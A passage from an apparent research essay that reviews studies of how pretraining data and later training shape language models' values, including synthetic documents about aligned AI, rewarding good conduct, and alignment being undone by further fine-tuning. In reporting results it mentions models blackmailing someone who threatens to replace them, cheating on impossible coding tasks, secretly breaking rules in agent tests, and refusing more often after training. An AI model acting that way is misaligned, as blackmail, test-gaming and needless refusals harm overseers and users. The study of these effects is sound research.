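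The post calls the idea speculative but cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models learned to treat documents differently depending on their quality. A reply cites a later study by Slocum and colleagues (2025), which found that how reliable a document's source was had little effect on whether a model absorbed the document's claims. The author answers that the same study found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world. The Slocum study also used only about 20 million tokens, compared with the 11 billion that Tice and colleagues generated, so neither side has evidence at the right scale.

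Another reply questions how a model would come to resent the documents. During pretraining, a model probably doesn't think about who is training it or why. To resent the documents later, it would have to remember them in detail and single them out from all the other synthetic text it had seen, much of which teaches mathematics or code. The author answers that a false picture of the world is different from an invented algebra problem, because a model may care about what is real and what its makers intended.

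Given the replies, the danger seems unlikely for current models, but it remains possible for models that can reason about their own training. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to test this. The reflections in Minder and colleagues' experiment look less vulnerable, because they comment on real documents instead of inventing events, and a marker shows where each one begins. Developers could reduce the risk further by labelling synthetic stories as stories and explaining their purpose, which both the author and the critics support. They could also give more weight to real writing that shows the conduct they want, though there may not be enough of it.

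### What one per cent of targeted text can't replace

A small amount of targeted text can change how a model behaves in situations that the text describes, and perhaps in some that it doesn't. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens of such text, so at that price 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would cost about $75,000. A developer worried about the effects of video or synthetic text could easily afford to add documents explaining how its assistant should treat people.

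Every model in these two experiments trained on at least 100 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, and the main ones on about 500 billion, so the results don't show that such documents could replace the other 99%. When a synthetic document describes an AI choosing to be honest with its developers, the model can draw on what it has learned from other text about honest people, suspicious employers and secrets that come out. Without that background, the document might teach it only that the word "honest" tends to follow the word "AI". The models that wrote the documents and reflections were also trained on human writing.

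The tests might not reveal what a model failed to learn because it saw less human text. Suppose a developer replaced most of its human text with video and added the same 1% of documents about good AI. The model might still choose to report a security flaw when asked to pick between two written options, but misjudge how a frightened person would react to bad news or fail to notice that a customer had overpaid by mistake. Neither experiment removed ordinary writing about people, so neither shows how much of it a model needs before a few targeted documents are enough to make it behave well.

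## Whether later training overrides what pretraining taught

Developers train base models further after pretraining, and if this later training determines how the model behaves, the pretraining mix matters much less. Later training could select among dispositions the base model already has, overwrite them, or create new ones.

Selecting and overwriting can produce the same behavior. In the earlier example of the two clerks, post-training selected the honest one by raising his weight from 80% to 98%. It could instead leave the weights alone and overwrite the dishonest clerk, so that he falsifies the waiting time 10% of the time instead of 90%. The two models behave differently only if a prompt or further training then raises the dishonest clerk's weight to 80%.

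| What post-training did | Falsified figures afterwards | Falsified figures once the dishonest clerk has 80% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the honest clerk | 7% | 73% |
| Reformed the dishonest clerk | 6% | 9% |

Researchers learn more about whether post-training has overridden pretraining by pushing a model back towards bad behaviour than by observing it in ordinary use. If post-training mostly selects among characters learned in pretraining, then pretraining still determines which characters are available and which can come back. If post-training thoroughly overwrites what pretraining taught, developers can worry less about the mix of pretraining data. Post-training may also build character that pretraining did not supply. This possibility matters most for a model pretrained mainly on video, and it has the least evidence.

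### Documents about AI, then reasoning training

Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI changed small models' choices even after post-training. At OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether the effect would last through training closer to a commercial model's. They started with a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had finished standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI. A third copy got neither set.

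All three models then got the same reasoning training, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. Korbak and colleagues left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or strengthen the documents' effect.

On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. The effect was weaker in seven chat tests, and the two models trained on documents scored about the same on five of them. On the other two, the model trained on aligned documents was less willing to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the model trained on misaligned documents showed more concern for people's long-term well-being. In agent tests, which gave the models chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average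 scores did not differ significantly.

Surprisingly, both kinds of document either raised the chat scores or left them unchanged, compared with no documents. Korbak and colleagues suggest that training on documents about alignment may help simply by making the subject more prominent. During reinforcement learning, the models also improved on every chat test except blackmail, even though the training tasks had nothing to do with values.

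Korbak and colleagues describe these results as early and list several limits. They tried only one kind of fictional document, 340 million tokens may be too few, and documents added earlier in pretraining might have a more lasting effect. They also didn't check whether the documents had made the models better at recognising tests.

Minder and colleagues' experiment suggests another explanation. Their model trained on moral reflections lost its advantage in dilemmas when the post-training examples didn't express the same values. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues' reasoning training had nothing to connect the assistant with the honest AI systems in the documents. The documents may have given the model a good character that later training failed to select rather than erased.

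### Rewarding good conduct directly

Another OpenAI team, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, rewarded the behaviour itself in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation was designed to test one of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and came with criteria for a good answer. The team trained one model with these conversations as 5% of its reinforcement learning data, and a baseline model with the same amount of computing on standard data alone.

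In one test conversation, a student had lost the measurements from a lab experiment, and the report was due in 45 minutes. The baseline model offered typical figures labelled as illustrative. The model trained on the traits told the student not to invent numbers, but to hand in an incomplete report and tell the teacher what had happened.

This model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests from outside its training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically clear on 30 of them, and three got clearly worse. In a stricter version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 tests in other areas. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, it scored 40% for not cheating, compared with 14% for the baseline.

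The rewards seem to have mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. Documents may work better when they give reasons, though. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which found that documents explaining why a model should behave well helped more in new situations than examples of good behaviour alone. Some of that benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

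Part of the improvement in Jagadeesh and colleagues' model may come from caution. It refused in 24% of the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the baseline, and in 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. But among cases in which neither model refused, their model still gave better answers on 19 of 20 tests. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on tests built from real user conversations.

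Two further tests pushed the models back towards bad behaviour. In the first, a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. This looks more like a change in the model's values than a selection among behaviours it had already learned, although very strong selection could have the same effect. In the second test, the models were fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08 for the model trained on the traits and by 0.36 for the comparison model. But the comparison model had had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have protected it just as well.

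Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that models may learn characters in pretraining, that a little supervised fine-tuning brings one out only shallowly, and that reinforcement learning can entrench it. If they are right, later training could do a lot to make up for a pretraining mix that gave good characters too little weight. The experiment doesn't show how much human writing pretraining must include for this to work. Training the model to be honest with patients may have reduced its cheating in code because it had already learned, from an enormous amount of text, that the two kinds of honesty go together.

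### Why pretrained tendencies can come back

Other researchers have found that post-training is easy to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this elasticity and divides it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it loses the effect when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

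Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. Suppose it has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and someone then adds a third, even smaller one. The model will fit both of the earlier datasets a little less well, but unequally. Up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{\text{loss of fit to the alignment data}}{\text{loss of fit to the pretraining data}} \approx \frac{\text{size of the pretraining data}}{\text{size of the alignment data}}$$

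If a model is pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and aligned on 1.5 billion, the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining dataset to a stiff spring and the alignment dataset to a weak one, joined end to end. The same pull stretches the weak spring much further.

The theory assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and recent data often has more influence than its size suggests, as Tice and colleagues found with documents added after midtraining. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a real model would lose its values.

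To test whether models resist later training, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters and saved copies along the way. They then trained earlier copies on the later copies' answers, and later copies on the earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers produced the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

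To test for rebound, a return to pretrained behaviour, two small models were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but became unsafe faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off. Rebound was stronger in models with more pretraining and, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in larger models. Some decline was inevitable because the second round of training taught unsafe answers directly, so only the pattern of the decline is evidence of rebound.

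Minder and colleagues also tried a gentler kind of further training, which wasn't meant to undo anything, by training their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models then chose worse in moral dilemmas, but those that had seen moral reflections from the start of pretraining still chose better than the others. Refusals weakened more. Direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and between 20% and 60% afterwards, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data prevented most of the damage.

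This fits a pattern that *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) attributes to two earlier papers, in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove later than the reverse. Pretrained tendencies aren't necessarily good, so if a model tends to fall back on them, a developer should care whether it was pretrained on advice columns, fraud manuals or traffic footage. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the pretraining data as a remedy, though they consider it expensive.

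### Losing compassion through helpfulness

Training a model to be helpful can also weaken its values by accident. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been midtrained on 3,000 synthetic examples of compassion for animals, as in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained copies of it further on either general helpfulness or coding, then asked the copies 30 questions in English.

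| Later training | Compassion score after supervised fine-tuning | Compassion score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |

In one question, a farmer wants to manage several hundred wild horses that are damaging his pastures. After supervised training on helpfulness, the model recommended a cull and fencing, and gave a budget. After training on code, it also presented a cull as the most effective option, but it raised the ethical problem and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

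Seawell and colleagues think that helpfulness training interferes more than coding training because it overlaps with moral advice, while coding uses other parts of what the model has learned. They add that such values may be suppressed rather than destroyed. A simpler explanation for some of the loss is that helpfulness training made the model worse in general. Its score on control questions fell from 56% to 22%, and two of the 20 answers they checked for quality were partly gibberish.

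The study has other weaknesses. Seawell and colleagues did not test a third subject, so they can't tell whether coding is unusually safe or helpfulness unusually harmful. They also did not compare these models with the original Llama, which would have shown how much of the 60.2% came from the midtraining. On 67 English questions about broader moral uncertainty, the coding model led by 25.5 points in one run and only 2.8 in another, so that result is unreliable. The compassion gap held up when they repeated the test.

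Even reinforcement learning on coding halved the compassion score. The two kinds of reinforcement learning used different reward models (programs that score answers), so the gap between 15.4% and 30.3% may not be due to the subject alone. Neither reward model was designed to protect compassion for animals, and a value that later training doesn't reward may be at risk whatever the subject, especially if the model learned it from only 3,000 examples.

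### Predicting people after post-training

Post-training also affects how well models predict people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. In one experiment, people pressed a key to say whether each word on a screen was a real English word. One participant decided that "seaplane" was not, which a model that always expects the correct answer would have predicted badly.

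In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. But the difference has been growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

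The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may capture people's shortcuts and biases, which post-training overwrites by rewarding correct answers. This would change how the models predict people's behaviour, but it doesn't show that they treat people worse. It could still cause harm, for example if an assistant expects customers to behave sensibly and doesn't foresee that one in a hurry will pay twice.

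Later training doesn't have to cause this loss. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on records of people's choices in some of these experiments. Fine-tuning improved its predictions of behaviour in new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations. A developer whose pretraining mix contained too little about people might therefore restore some of the model's ability to predict human behaviour later, if it had suitable records of that behaviour.

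### Post-training a model that has read very little

All of these experiments started from models pretrained on a lot of text, so they don't show whether post-training, which consists mostly of language, could teach norms to a model that had learned mainly from video.

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Their evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, because they tested models with at most 3 billion parameters and used supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, without reinforcement learning.

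Later training can teach more than its examples state. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), training six models on people's reactions shifted them towards the underlying beliefs by 14 to 23 percentage points on items outside the training data. But these were ordinary language models too, and may already have learned which beliefs go with which reactions.

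Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to think about how training builds something new in a model, although the paper concerns skills, not values. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. If a model solves a problem once in five attempts, training has many successes to reward. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, there is only a 1% chance of seeing any success in 1,000 attempts.

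Qu tested this on three small language models with artificial tasks that combined several steps. Some models could do every step reliably but still didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A modest number of worked examples fixed this, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. When a model can't do the individual steps, Qu recommends teaching those first.

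In the online shop, the final step of sending back the extra £50 is easy, because even a model that chose at random would sometimes do it, and training could reward that. The harder steps are noticing the overpayment, realising that the customer doesn't know about it, and understanding why keeping the money would be wrong. A model that couldn't do these things could still learn to refund any payment larger than the bill. It would then return a tip the customer meant to leave, and do nothing for a customer who had accidentally ordered the same coat twice.

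More reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily make up for having less human text in pretraining. Some developers now use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining, but the model trains mostly on its own attempts, so this adds little human writing. Human norms would have to come through the rewards. A developer could score the answers with a language model that had learned its norms from people, but from a score of 0.2 the new model could learn only that an answer was poor. To learn that the answer would make a customer feel cheated, the new model would need an explanation and enough language to understand it.

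The developer could supply that language, and the amount needed may be manageable. Basic moral recognition in Reblitz-Richardson's small model levelled off after about 19 billion tokens of ordinary text. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million post-training conversations, which would total about 1.1 billion tokens at perhaps 500 tokens each. Normal post-training might therefore supply only about an eighteenth of the text needed. But 19 billion tokens is only 0.13% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, so a developer could easily add that much human writing after the video, although this would be a late stage of pretraining on text.

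That would probably be enough to teach a model which acts people condemn, but it is much less certain to make the model avoid them. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as such a strong default of current training that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. Marks and colleagues attribute this default to the many human characters that a model learns in pretraining. A model trained mainly on video of people might learn similar characters from watching them, or it might have few for post-training to select.

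The order of training could also matter. A model trained first to predict or act from video and simulation, and only later on human writing, would learn the word "honest" after many of its habits had formed. Minder and colleagues found that reflections introduced late in training did not improve models' choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, even when the models had already been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of text.
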